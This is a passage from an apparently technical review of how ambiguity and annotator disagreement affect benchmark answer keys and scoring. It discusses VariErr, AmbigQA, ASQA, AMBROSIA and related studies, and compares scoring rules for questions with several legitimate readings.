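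The table below shows what happened to the labels across all 500 items. It counts a label once per item, no matter how many annotators gave it. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the level expected by chance.

| Labels included | Number of labels | Labels per item | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round labels | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
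| Labels their authors still accepted | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Labels at least two other annotators accepted | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Agreement rose partly because removing unpopular labels leaves fewer disagreements. After the authors' own verdicts, items still had an average of 1.5 labels, so much of the disagreement remained. Annotators withdrew 25% of the contradiction labels and 20% of the entailment labels, but only 6% of the neutral ones.

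The paper reports that annotators identified 188 items, or 37.6%, as errors, but this can't be the number of items with a wrong label. The number of labels fell by 129, from 878 to 749, so at most 129 items (26%) can have lost one. The 188 items are probably those with at least one explanation that its author no longer accepted, since there were 221 such explanations. This interpretation fits Choi's figures, in which 117 of the 333 items with more than one first-round label had at least one label that counted as an error.

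Each of the four annotators spent about 41 hours on the procedure, and their combined time was roughly 20 minutes per item. This may be practical for a small benchmark or for the disputed part of a large one.

To test whether they could find the same errors with less work, Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious in three ways. The 100 most suspicious labels included 35 errors when ranked by fewest votes from ChaosNLI's 100 annotators, 42 when ranked by how few VariErr annotators had chosen the label, and 47 when ranked by how rarely the other annotators accepted its explanations. A random selection of 100 labels would contain about 15 errors.

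These results suggest that a few careful annotators can be more useful than a large crowd. But the comparison favours the VariErr annotators, because their own verdicts defined the errors. The rule also makes a label given by one annotator easier to remove than one given by four, since all four would have to change their minds.

### Whether authors can judge their own labels

Annotators can defend a weak label or give up a reasonable one, and both happened on a single VariErr item. The item's premise is that students of human misery "can savor its underlying sadness", and its hypothesis is that they will be delighted to see how sad it is. One annotator chose entailment and stood by it, although "can savor" doesn't mean "will be delighted" and two other annotators rejected the explanation.

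Another annotator chose neutral, because the premise doesn't make clear whether the students will be delighted. This annotator later rejected that explanation, but two colleagues accepted it. The neutral label was kept only because one of those colleagues had also chosen neutral and still agreed with that choice. Otherwise, the rule would have counted a reasonable label as an error.

Chew and colleagues found that, in the VariErr data, how often people changed their minds and rejected their own explanations varied greatly between annotators but hardly at all between items. They estimate that a typical annotator rejects about 7% of their own explanations, compared with about 21% for someone one standard deviation stricter and 2% for someone one standard deviation more lenient. These estimates are rough because there were only four annotators, but they suggest that the number of "errors" partly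 reflects who did the checking.

An annotator may also label the same text differently at different times. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) examined one expert's repeated annotations of the same text and found that the expert divided it in the same places each time but often gave the parts different labels. An annotator who rejects an old explanation may therefore have noticed a mistake or may prefer another valid reading that day. Answers to narrower questions may change less. When Choi reclassified the logical structure of 60 sentences after at least three days, the two sets of labels agreed almost perfectly.

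Judgments by other annotators avoid some of these problems but can remove legitimate minority readings. For neutral labels in VariErr, annotators stood by 92 of their own explanations that their colleagues rejected. The votes don't show whether those annotators were stubborn or had noticed something the others missed. Someone building an answer key could accept labels that both the original annotator and the colleagues support, drop those that both reject, and send the rest to an expert.

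### Shared truth and individual truth

Whether a label counts as an error also depends on what researchers compare it with. Chew and colleagues distinguish a shared truth, which is the same for everyone, from an individual truth, which can differ between annotators. With a shared truth, the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t depends on

μ(j) + β(j) + ρ(i) + σ(i, j, t).

Here μ(j) is the item's true label, β(j) is the item's difficulty, ρ(i) is the annotator's lasting tendencies, and σ(i, j, t) is passing noise such as tiredness. For an individual truth, they replace μ(j) with

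μ(i, j) = μ(j) + δ(i, j),

where δ(i, j) is the stable difference between this annotator's interpretation of the item and the common one. An annotator can still make mistakes under this definition, but a mistake is now a departure from their own considered view.

Chew and colleagues applied both definitions to VariErr. The shared truth was the label whose explanations received the most approval, and the individual truth was each annotator's later verdict on their own explanation. They called an item ambiguous if the annotators had judged more than one label valid. The odds of an error on ambiguous items were nine times as high as on others under the shared truth, but about a third lower under the individual truth. Annotators often departed from the consensus on ambiguous items, but they were less likely to reject their own explanations than on other items.

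The first result is partly circular, since at least one annotator will usually disagree with the consensus on an item with two accepted labels. The second is more informative because, if ambiguity mainly made annotators careless, they would probably have rejected more of their own explanations for ambiguous items.

Another analysis of who accepted whose explanations found that some judges were much stricter than others, and that some pairs of annotators accepted each other's explanations more often than their general strictness would predict. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truth describes this dataset better. But items differed almost as much as judges did, which would also happen if there were a shared truth and some items were hard. The researchers also point out that two annotators may agree because they had the same training or use the same faulty shortcut. Evidence of individual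 truth in a benchmark is a reason to examine the different readings before choosing one answer for the key.

### Explanations written by language models

Because VariErr needed so much human work, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) tried to do both rounds with language models in *EVADE*. They asked four Llama and Qwen models to write every reasonable explanation for each label of the 500 VariErr items, and let the models decline if there was none. Each model then scored its own explanations from 0 to 1, and a label counted as an error if all its explanations scored below a threshold.

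The models rarely declined to justify a label. Three of them justified all three labels for practically every item, while the human annotators had used an average of 1.76 labels per item. These models also explained labels that no annotator had chosen, so a plausible explanation from a model is weak evidence that a second reading is legitimate.

The scoring step removed some of the excess but didn't reliably find the labels people had withdrawn. Zuo and colleagues measured this with average precision, which is higher when the true errors are near the top of a ranking. The best model reached 26.8%, compared with 14.7% for a random ranking and 46.5% for the judgments of VariErr's other annotators. The models were from 2024, so current ones may do better.

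A second experiment raises doubts about the human verdicts as well. Zuo and colleagues trained two small models on VariErr labels and tested how well they predicted the spread of 100 votes on other ChaosNLI items. Removing the labels that their own annotators had rejected widened the gap between predicted and actual votes, measured by KL divergence, from about 0.17 to 0.25 for both models.

This doesn't prove that the rejected labels were valid, because the 100 votes include the crowd's mistakes, and a model can predict the votes better by learning the common ones. When Zuo and colleagues instead removed the labels that language models had flagged, models trained on the remaining labels chose the right label more often. But in 23 of 24 runs, they predicted the spread of votes no better than models trained on all the labels. Predicting what people will answer and identifying valid answers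 are different tasks, so a filter that helps with one may not help with the other.

### Competitions that keep the disagreement

In some competitions, AI systems now try to predict disagreement among annotators. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third round of one such series, which covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and natural language inference (NLI). Systems predicted the distribution of each item's labels in one task and each annotator's answer in the other.

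The best systems used information about individual annotators, such as their earlier labels. On the NLI data, the best system predicted individual answers with a 12% error rate, compared with 35% for always guessing the most common answer. On the irony data, which had 506 annotators instead of four, only the winning system was significantly better than that simple guess (29% against 32%). Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't show whether systems can predict new people's answers.

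If a system can predict how a particular person will answer, that person's disagreement with others isn't purely random. It may still be a mistake, since people can misunderstand an instruction in the same way every time. The competition's NLI data came from VariErr but included only the first-round labels, so systems earned credit for predicting labels that annotators later withdrew. One of these labels implied that preprints priced at 5 or 6 cents can cost $5.

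*SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026) describes a competition that used short stories, each with an ambiguous word. Five people rated how plausible a given meaning was on a scale from 1 to 5, and systems tried to predict the average. One of the two main measures counted a prediction as correct if it was within one standard deviation of that average. This makes the most disputed items the easiest to get right. If the ratings are 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, the average is 3 and the standard deviation is about 2, so almost any prediction on the scale passes. The average also hides that four of the five people had a clear opinion about the word's meaning.

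## Answer keys that allow for several readings

Evaluators who know that an item has several legitimate readings still have to decide which responses earn credit. That decision can change a model's score by ten points or more even if its responses stay the same.

### Six scoring rules

The question "What date is 60 days after 05/01/2026?" has two right answers, 6 March and 30 June, which together form the set W(x). In the table below, a is the model's answer, k is the answer in an ordinary key, and w(i) is the right answer under reading i.

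| Rule | Score for one item |
|---|---|
| One key | 1 if a = k, otherwise 0 |
| Any reading | 1 if a is in W(x), otherwise 0 |
| Stated reading | 1 if the response names reading i and a = w(i), otherwise 0 |
| Full set | F1, a combination of precision and recall |
| Label distribution | closeness to the spread of people's answers |
| Exclusion | none, because the item no longer counts |

A single answer key is the easiest to write and works well when the question has one reading. When the question is ambiguous, the grade also depends on whether the model happened to choose the question writer's reading.

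The any-reading rule accepts both dates and still rejects 5 July, which is wrong under either reading. The evaluator has to find every legitimate reading first, because the rule rejects any right answer missing from W(x). Accepting more answers also makes guessing easier. If two of the four options in a multiple-choice question are right, a random guess passes half the time instead of a quarter. If a yes-or-no question has readings with opposite answers, either answer passes, so the result provides no information about the model's ability.

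Under the stated-reading rule, "30 June, taking the date as 1 May" passes and both bare dates fail. "30 June, taking the date as 5 January" also fails, though the any-reading rule would accept it if the grader looked only at the date. The stated-reading rule is unfair to a model told to give only the answer, so the prompt has to ask for the assumption. But a model can infer from that request that the question may be ambiguous. Grading is also harder, since models can describe the same reading in many ways.

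The full-set rule asks for all the right answers. If A is the set of answers in a response, and |A| is the number of answers in it, then

precision P = |A ∩ W(x)| / |A|,

recall R = |A ∩ W(x)| / |W(x)|,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Precision is the share of the given answers that are right, and recall is the share of the right answers that the response gives. The response "30 June" has a precision of 1 and a recall of ½, so its F1 is about 0.67. A response with both dates scores 1. One that also gives 5 July scores 0.8, so a wrong extra answer lowers the score less here than a missing right one.

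Scoring answers by F1 encourages guessing. Suppose a question has two right answers and the model is sure of one. Adding a second answer raises F1 from 0.67 to 1 if it is right and lowers it to 0.5 if it is wrong. On average, adding the second answer raises the score if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right, which is a low standard for something a user may rely on.

A label distribution compares the model with a group of people. If q(l) is the share of annotators who gave answer l, and p(l) is the share of the model's repeated responses that gave it, one possible score is

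1 − ½ × Σ |p(l) − q(l)|,

where Σ adds up the differences for all the answers. Suppose 70 of 100 people answer 30 June and 30 answer 6 March. A model that always answers 30 June scores 0.7. A model that picks between the two dates at random, in the same 70–30 proportion, scores 1, although every user still gets a silent reading. This rule suits predictions of human judgment better than questions of fact.

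Excluding ambiguous items avoids all these choices, but the evaluator then learns nothing about how the model handles them. It makes most sense when nobody could list the answers. Lee and colleagues don't score the quality of responses to questions such as "Who won?", because the only sensible reference answer is a general request for more detail. They also exclude clear questions with an unlimited range of acceptable answers. The date question has only two right answers, so excluding it would discard an item that a grader can score. Evaluators who can still edit the question can also add the missing words, so that one key is enough.

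### One set of responses, four scores

Suppose a benchmark has 80 clear items and 20 ambiguous ones. A model answers 72 of the clear items correctly. On 16 of the ambiguous items, its answer is right under some legitimate reading. Of those 16 answers, nine match the single key, and in six the model correctly states which reading it is answering.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One key | (72 + 9) / 100 | 81% |
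| Any reading | (72 + 16) / 100 | 88% |
| Exclusion | 72 / 80 | 90% |
| Stated reading | (72 + 6) / 100 | 78% |

The single key rejects 11 of the 20 ambiguous responses, but only four are wrong under every reading. The other seven are legitimate answers missing from the key. Ten of the 16 legitimate answers are silent readings, which explains the ten-point difference between the second score and the fourth. Excluding the ambiguous items gives the highest score because the model did better on the clear items (90%) than on the ambiguous ones, even with every reading accepted (80%).

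The rule can also change which of two models looks better. Suppose a second model answers 70 clear items correctly and gives legitimate answers to 17 ambiguous ones. Of those 17 answers, 10 match the key, and in 15 the model states which reading it used.

| Rule | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 81% | 80% |
| Any reading | 88% | 87% |
| Exclusion | 90% | 87.5% |
| Stated reading | 78% | 85% |

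The first model is slightly ahead on three of the four scores, but the second is seven points ahead when the response has to state its reading. That difference would matter to anyone choosing a model for users who ask incomplete questions. A grader can compute all four scores by recording, for each response to an ambiguous item, whether it matches the original key, whether it is in W(x), and whether it correctly names its reading.

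The full-set rule would give the first model a total of 82.7%, assuming each ambiguous item has two right answers and the model never gives more than one. Each of its 16 legitimate answers would then earn two thirds of a point.

### AmbigQA and the list of answers

Benchmarks that asked models to find facts in a large collection of text used to assume one answer per question. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task of finding every plausible answer. Its 14,042 questions come from NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions, which is a dataset of questions people typed into Google. Paid workers searched Wikipedia for all the answers to each question. When they found more than one, they wrote a slightly different version of the question for each answer, so that each version had only that answer.

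One question was "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" The film premiered at the Odeon Leicester Square in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. The answer key therefore has two pairs, each with a rewritten question and a date.

A system also has to produce pairs of questions and answers. If its pair i has question xᵢ and answer yᵢ, the grader looks for reference pairs with the same answer and gives the prediction a correctness score:

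cᵢ = the highest value of f(xᵢ, x̄ⱼ) among reference pairs j whose answer matches yᵢ, or 0 if none matches.

Here x̄ⱼ is the question in reference pair j, and f measures how similar two questions are on a scale from 0 to 1. With m predicted pairs and n reference pairs, precision is the sum of the cᵢ divided by m, recall is the same sum divided by n, and F1 combines them as before. If f is set to 1 for every pair, the score depends only on the answers.

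A stricter version of f compares the words that each rewrite adds to or deletes from the original question. For "Who made the play the crucible?", the reference rewrite replaces "made" with "wrote". A system that adds "in 2012" instead gets no credit for that pair, because the two rewrites share no changes. This is a form of the stated-reading rule, since the system must show which question it is answering.

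Scoring a rewritten question by comparing its words with a reference can penalise a good rewrite. Asked when New York was founded, one system correctly gave 1624 for the Dutch settlement and 1664 for the English renaming. Its rewritten questions scored only 0.67 because their wording differed from the reference, although Min and colleagues considered them correct too.

Even careful people don't find the same readings of a question. When two workers listed answers independently, their lists agreed with an F1 of only 60.8%. After a third worker checked and combined the lists, the results had 89% agreement with the researchers' own answers on a sample of 50 questions. Some lists also needed an arbitrary cutoff. For "When does the new family guy season come out?", workers gave dates for at most the three most recent seasons before 2018.

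The best system in the study had about 50% precision and 25% recall on questions with several answers. Min and colleagues examined 50 of its predictions and found 20 that gave some but not all of the right answers. In 15 of those, the system gave just one answer. That answer was arguably the most likely one in four cases, but in the other 11 it was hard to justify preferring it to the other right answers.

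In the same sample, the system answered 13 of 20 single-answer questions correctly, or 65%, while the best systems scored about 42% on NQ-Open as a whole. Part of the gap may arise because a single key understates accuracy on ambiguous questions, but single-answer questions may also be easier, and 20 questions are too few for a precise estimate.

### One response that covers every reading

A list of answers may not help a user who doesn't know why there are several. *ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" France had two rulers that year because of a revolution, which a list of two names would leave out. The dataset therefore pairs 6,316 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA with paragraph-length answers that cover the readings and explain how they are related.

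Their simplest measure is the share of readings whose short answer appears somewhere in the response. It doesn't test whether the response matches each answer to the right reading. One system, asked who won the mayoral race in St. Petersburg, Florida, wrote that Rick Kriseman won in 2016 and Rick Baker in 2017. There was no election in 2016, and Kriseman won in 2017. But the reference lists Kriseman for both 2013 and 2017 and a third man for 2009, so a grader that only searches for names would give the response credit for two of the three readings.

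A second measure, Disambig-F1, tests the connection. A small language model reads the response and tries to answer each rewritten question from it. If question k has n(k) readings, and φ(k, i) is the word overlap between the extracted answer and the reference for reading i, the score for that question is

(1 / n(k)) × Σ φ(k, i),

and the final figure is the average over all questions. Despite its name, this is mainly a measure of recall, as Stelmakh and colleagues point out. The "F1" refers to the overlap between the words of two short answers. A response that adds an invented reading loses nothing directly, though the extra text may confuse the model that reads it.

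To discourage padding, the researchers combine Disambig-F1 with ROUGE-L, a measure of how closely a response's wording follows an answer written by a person:

DR = √(Disambig-F1 × ROUGE-L).

The results show why recall alone isn't enough. A search system that returned a single Wikipedia passage, averaging 197 words, included 45% of the short answers. A language model that wrote 63-word responses from such passages included 34%. Yet human judges who compared responses to 45 questions rated the two about equally overall.

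People who wrote answers without seeing the list of readings included 52% of the expected short answers, compared with 98% for those who had the list. A model that includes half of the expected answers may therefore be doing about as well as a person who researches the question from scratch. The lists are also open to dispute. ASQA's annotators questioned the readings of 474 items, about 7% of those they worked on, and the researchers left those items out.

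Later researchers kept these measures. *Diversify-verify-adapt* (2024), for example, uses Disambig-F1 for ASQA and an F1 score over answers for SituatedQA, the dataset of questions that depend on time or place. The CondAmbigQA dataset attaches a condition to each answer. The key to the Harry Potter question there would give 4 November for the London premiere and 16 November for the general release, so a grader could check the condition and the date together.

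### Database questions with a query for each reading

With databases, we can test more exactly whether two readings differ. In *AMBROSIA*, Saparina and Lapata (2024) study questions that a model must translate into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They call a question ambiguous if it has at least two legitimate translations that return different results from the same database. This matches the definition of W(x), except that a computer can obtain its members by running the queries.

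AMBROSIA's answer key has a query for each reading of an ambiguous question. For example, "What activities does each gym offer?" can mean a separate list for each gym or the activities that all the gyms have in common. In the example database the gyms share only yoga, so the two queries give different results. Some questions have three readings, such as those where "banking institution" can mean a bank, a branch or both.

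The best model in the 2024 study, Llama 3 70B, had a recall of 31% on ambiguous questions and 66% on clear ones. The models often produced a query for only one reading. An evaluator whose key had a single query would have graded some of these responses fully correct and others fully wrong, depending on which reading the key used.

Saparina and Lapata exclude uncertainty about the form of the output, such as whether a result may contain extra columns. Their readings therefore differ only in meaning, but graders still need a rule for extra columns. They also generated new databases for the benchmark, because a question about gyms, for example, is ambiguous only if the data allow both readings. If no two gyms offered the same class, someone asking this question would be unlikely to mean the shared classes.

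### Dates, numerical ranges and units

When a question leaves only one kind of detail open, evaluators often don't need a full list of rewritten questions. In *Date Fragments*, Bhatia and colleagues put every valid date in the key, and a response passes if it contains any one of them without contradicting it. The key can also include different formats for the same date, such as "03/04/2025" and "April 3, 2025". A model that writes "03/04/2025" may mean March 4, but evaluators can avoid this ambiguity by asking for the month in words.

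Grading still requires judgment even with a long list of accepted forms. In a later benchmark covering five languages, Bhatia and colleagues had GPT-4o grade responses using a list of accepted forms for each answer. Its grades matched those of the majority of human graders on 87% of 250 responses.

Numeric questions need a range of accepted values as well as a list of accepted answers. *SimpleQA Verified* gives each numeric question a range, replacing the old instruction that a response must match the key to its last significant figure. Counts up to 50 must be exact, numbers from 51 to 10,000 usually have a margin of about 1%, and larger numbers may have about 5%. For the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019, the key is 8,282, with a range of 8,199 to 8,365. A response of 8,333, which the old grader rejected, now passes.

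This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's main score from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions. Some ranges are generous. One question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, but the grader accepts anything from about 2.01 million to 2.22 million. A range allows for rounding and small differences between sources, but it can't represent two readings whose answers are far apart. *SimpleQA Verified* removed clearly ambiguous questions and numerical questions whose sources differed from the key by more than 5%.

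Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, combine a list with a margin. Each requested quantity has a set E of accepted values, which may include alternatives for different sign conventions. For example, one textbook may treat downward motion as positive and another as negative. After converting units, the grader accepts a value a if

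min |a − e| / |e| ≤ 0.05,

where the minimum is over all values e in E. The answer therefore has to be within 5% of at least one accepted value. If a problem asks for several quantities, all of them must pass.

An answer key that accepts either sign can hide a mistake. Ran and colleagues report that models often lose a minus sign during long calculations, and with such a key the grader can't tell this error from a different sign convention. Asking the model to state which direction is positive would distinguish the two cases.

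Converting temperatures between units needs similar care. A model that answers 25 °C instead of 20 °C is off by 25% on the Celsius scale but by less than 2% in kelvins, where the values are about 298 and 293. If a grader converts both values to kelvins before applying a 5% margin, the wrong answer passes. A fixed margin in degrees would avoid this.

Ran and colleagues list alternatives only for such conventions. They discarded problems with several defensible answers, though they acknowledge that many real calculations in the field are like this. Their scores therefore measure how well models solve well-posed textbook problems.

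*MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, shows what can happen when both the question and the key omit a convention. Its grader converts units, compares the result with one reference value, and rejects any response that lists alternatives. It treats grays and sieverts as different quantities because they measure different kinds of radiation dose, although both equal a joule per kilogram.

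Some items ask how thick a wall must be to shield a radiotherapy room but don't give the "use factor" for radiation that the patient scatters. This factor depends on how often the beam points in each direction. The key uses a factor of 1, as the governing report's formula does, but the report's worked examples for scattering at 30 degrees use ¼, which makes the wall 4.8% to 27.9% thinner. The grading margin is 1%, so an answer that uses ¼ in these cases would be marked wrong.

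Nusrat regraded the responses and found that 12 rejected answers, from six models, followed the published report. Accepting them would raise Gemini 4 Argon's calculation score from 99.5% to 100% and GPT-6.1 Sol's from 99.7% to 99.8%. Nine of the 12 used the factor of ¼, which is a second reading of the question. The other three followed a rule in the report that differed from one stated in the question. They are harder to defend because the question had specified which rule to use, even if it did so badly.

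The change wouldn't affect which pairs of models differed significantly. It matters more for anyone studying the best models' remaining errors. The four highest-scoring models had nine rejected answers between them, and four of those answers followed the report. The next version of the benchmark will state both conventions, so that each question has one answer.

### Strict and lenient scores for code

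A deprecated function still works, but the library's developers advise against using it, often because they plan to remove it. An answer that uses one is correct if the task requires only code that runs in a given version, but incorrect if the task requires code that follows current practice.

In *Environment-Aware Code Generation*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) calculate a score for each reading. The lenient score counts any solution that passes the tests, while the strict score counts only those that also avoid deprecated functions. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 82 tasks that required writing new code and 82 that required adapting existing code to another version. The table includes a variant of the model that received relevant documentation or examples.

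| Task and model | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| New code, basic model | 22.0% | 30.5% |
| New code, with documentation | 24.4% | 28.0% |
| Adapted code, basic model | 42.7% | 64.6% |
| Adapted code, with documentation | 43.9% | 67.1% |

For new code, the documentation appears to help under the strict rule and to hurt under the lenient one. Each difference is only two tasks out of 82, so neither is good evidence about the documentation. The two rules' scores differ much more for adapted code, where 18 of the basic model's 53 working solutions used a deprecated function. A reader who saw only the strict score might conclude that those 18 programs didn't work.

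Publishing both scores is practical when the same two readings apply to every item in the benchmark. It works less well for a mixed set of questions, where "strict" would mean something different for each one.

### Credit for lucky guesses

The any-reading rule gives a model credit even when it misunderstands what the user meant. In the example with 100 items, 16 of the 20 responses to ambiguous questions pass, although only nine fit the author's reading. If the score is meant to measure how often users get what they wanted, 80% on those items is too high.

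A test of knowledge doesn't have to measure whether a model can guess which date order the question's author uses. Nothing in the question indicates the order, and knowledge about calendars wouldn't help the model work it out. A model that correctly adds 60 days to either date has shown the skill the question was meant to test. If the conversation makes the user's meaning clear, for instance because the user has just mentioned a meeting in January, only one reading is legitimate and the other answer should fail.

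A single key doesn't remove luck either. Two models with the same knowledge can get different scores because only one of them usually puts the month first, as the question's author did. The nine matches in the example may be lucky guesses in the same sense as the other seven answers. The any-reading rule at least treats them all alike, so it is fairer for comparing what models know.

This defence works only if a mistaken model is unlikely to match an accepted answer by chance. That holds for dates, where the key accepts two of hundreds of possible answers, but not for a yes-or-no question whose two readings have opposite answers, because the key would accept both. Evaluators should exclude such a question from a knowledge score or require the model to state its reading.

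They also need to stop models from listing guesses, without rejecting a response that correctly gives both dates. For ambiguous items, they can require every answer in the response to belong to W(x), or in the notation above,

A ⊆ W(x), with at least one answer in A.

"6 March or 30 June, depending on the date format" then passes, while "6 March, 30 June or 5 July" fails.

For an assistant that people rely on, the stated-reading rule is a better measure. A user who sees "30 June, taking the date as 1 May" can notice the wrong assumption and correct it. But the rule gives no credit to a model that asks which date the user meant, so an evaluation of assistants also needs a way to score clarifying questions.

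## Adding the missing context to the question

Evaluators can add the missing context to the question instead of listing several answers in the key, for example by changing 05/01/2026 to "1 May 2026". If the wording can't change, they can give the context to the grader, for example by telling an LLM judge that the asker is American. But the model doesn't know who is asking, so this judge would reject 6 March even though the question allows it. Evaluators can use context that only the grader sees to find out which reading a model assumes by default, but not to show that the model made a mistake.

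### Rewriting unclear questions

Huang and colleagues measured how much models improve when someone adds the missing details. To find unclear questions, they had ten open-weight language models label questions as fully specified or underspecified. They checked the models' labels against existing labels for 855 questions from earlier datasets and for another 150 questions checked by a researcher with linguistic expertise. The best model, Qwen3-4B, labeled 71% of the first set correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing, and 77% of the second.

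They then ran this classifier on 3,824 questions from four benchmarks. It flagged 15.9% of TriviaQA's quiz questions and 53.4% of the questions in FRAMES, which require the model to combine several facts. Natural Questions and HotpotQA fell in between.

These shares are rough estimates. A classifier that wrongly flags a quarter of clear questions would flag at least a quarter of any benchmark, even one with only clear questions. The share flagged in TriviaQA was lower, so the error rate must differ between benchmarks, and the two accuracy figures can't be used to correct the estimates. The FRAMES figure is probably too high because it includes questions with only one reading, such as the one about Liszt's father.

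GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote the flagged questions. Each received the original question, the classifier's reasoning and the answer key, and had to add context without changing what the question was about. Each model then answered the questions the other had rewritten. The table shows the word overlap between their answers and the key, measured by F1.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o, before and after | Gemini 2.5 Flash, before and after |
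|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0% → 57.3% | 38.8% → 50.0% |
| HotpotQA | 34.6% → 51.8% | 41.2% → 50.6% |
| FRAMES | 24.4% → 41.6% | 37.1% → 46.5% |
| TriviaQA | 75.8% → 83.6% | 76.0% → 74.4% |

Only Gemini's TriviaQA score fell. Huang and colleagues say they expected this exception because quiz questions already contain enough information, but GPT-4o gained 7.8 points on the same benchmark. The fall may be due to chance, since the classifier had flagged only about 159 TriviaQA questions. When language models judged the answers instead, Gemini's score on these questions rose from 84.3% to 87.6%.

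### Whether clearer wording explains the gain

The rewriters knew the answers, so they could have made the questions easier as well as clearer, and several of the published examples suggest that they did.

| Original question | Answer key | What the rewrite did |
|---|---|---|
| Which month came second in the Roman calendar? | April | stated that March came first |
| Who was the King of Siam during the 6th deadliest single-day terrorist attack in US history? | Prajadhipok | named the attack and gave its date |
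| What colloquial umbrella do Rutgers and many Ivy League schools fall under? | colonial colleges | mentioned "the colonial period" |
| Who owns the majority of the US debt? | Japan and China | asked for the two largest foreign holders |

The Roman calendar changed over time, so the first question has two readings. Adding the word "early" would have settled which one was meant. The rewrite also stated that the year began in March, so the model only had to name the month after March. The question about US debt instead had a wrong answer key, since Japan and China own far less than half of the debt, and the rewrite changed the question to fit that key.

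Huang and colleagues checked for leaked answers by measuring how many words each question shared with its answer key. The overlap increased after rewriting but stayed low, around 0.1 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. This check would catch "colonial" but not the hint about March, which shares no words with "April".

The experiment also has no control group of clear questions rewritten in the same way. If scores on those questions rose just as much, ambiguity couldn't explain the gain. Huang and colleagues call the experiment an upper-bound analysis, and its results are best read as the largest gain that clearer wording could produce.

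Majurski and Matuszek (2026), in *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context*, took more care to prevent leaks. Their rewriters saw the answer and a background passage with the answer removed. An LLM judge then rated how much each question revealed about the answer, and the researchers discarded any rewrite that revealed more than the original. Accuracy still rose by an average of 13 points. On part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, GPT-5 mini improved from 13.9% to 37.2%.

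This makes obvious hints less likely to explain the whole gain, but the rewriters could still use the answer in subtler ways. For example, a rewriter changed a question about what kind of lasers use zinc sulfide crystals to one about which part of the electromagnetic spectrum those lasers operate in. The background passage doesn't mention the spectrum, so the rewriter probably took that detail from the answer.

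Two other results raise doubts. On the Humanity's Last Exam questions, rewriting was not consistently better than putting the background passage before the original question, so the extra information may matter more than the clearer wording. The gain also disappeared when the models had to rewrite the questions themselves before answering. Majurski and Matuszek conclude that rewriting has to be a separate step. But a model taking the test presumably couldn't see the answer, so an answer leak in the main experiment would also explain this result.

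### Giving judges the user's context

Many questions that people ask chatbots have no answer key. A good response to "Is coffee good for you?" depends on whether the asker has high blood pressure, so a judge comparing two responses has to guess who is asking. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o classify 3,580 such queries from five benchmarks. It labelled 76% open-ended, 19% subjective and 18% incomplete, but only 2% ambiguous, defined as having several interpretations. The study is therefore mainly about which response is more useful rather than which is correct.

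Three language models all classified 1,881 of the queries as needing context. They generated follow-up questions, such as "Do you have hypertension?", with possible answers, and the researchers kept the questions that all three models rated as important, about nine per query. GPT-4o then chose one answer to each question, and together these answers described an imaginary user.

Human and LLM judges compared responses from three pairs of models under three conditions: nobody saw the context, only the judges saw it, or both the judges and the models saw it. The table shows the results for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Agreement is the average share of judges who sided with the majority. Comparisons that neither model won were ties.

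| Who saw the context | Agreement: people | Agreement: LLM judges | GPT-4o and Gemini wins: people | GPT-4o and Gemini wins: LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 71% | 68% | 40%, 49% | 39%, 53% |
| Judges only | 75% | 78% | 41%, 51% | 54%, 46% |
| Judges and models | 76% | 75% | 53%, 33% | 68%, 32% |

Across all three pairs, context raised agreement by 3 to 11 points among LLM judges and by 3 to 9 points among people. Only one of the six increases among people was statistically significant.

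The judges' instructions changed along with the context. LLM judges without the context chose the better response, while those with it had to check whether each response took account of every follow-up answer, then prefer the one that covered more of them. The human judges also went through the follow-up answers one by one before choosing. A checklist can make judges more consistent whatever is on it, so the study can't separate the effect of the context from that of the new instructions.

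When only the judges saw the context, LLM judges switched to preferring GPT-4o, but people still preferred Gemini. People preferred GPT-4o only after the models had seen the context and could adapt their responses to it. That condition tests how well a model uses information about a person, so its ranking doesn't show that the original ranking was wrong.

### The date in the system prompt

Evaluators sometimes add context without noticing. A chat model usually receives a system prompt, which is text that comes before the user's message, and the software that prepares it often inserts the current date. The same evaluation can then use a different prompt every day. Two studies, from September and November 2026, tested whether this matters for questions whose answers don't depend on the date.

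The September study, *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026), ran nine models on six datasets and changed only the date in the system prompt, trying every day of 2024. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst dates on three kinds of task.

| Task | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 2.5 points | 6.1 points |
| School mathematics | 7.8 points | 14.4 points |
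| Programming | 4.8 points | 7.3 points |

These gaps are between the highest and lowest scores across a whole year, and the typical variation is much smaller. For Llama 3.1 8B on the multiple-choice test MMLU, the standard deviation across dates was about half a percentage point. Changing the order of the answer options had a similar effect. No date was reliably better than the others, and a date that raised one model's score was about as likely to lower another's.

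In November, *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) examined individual answers from six open models on 96 items from each of four benchmarks, using nine dates from 2024 to 2026. Between two dates, a median of 6.6% of items switched between right and wrong, but accuracy changed by a median of only 2.3 points because most of the gains and losses cancelled out. Moving the date by one day flipped 4.3% of items, about as many as changing how many questions the computer processed at once.

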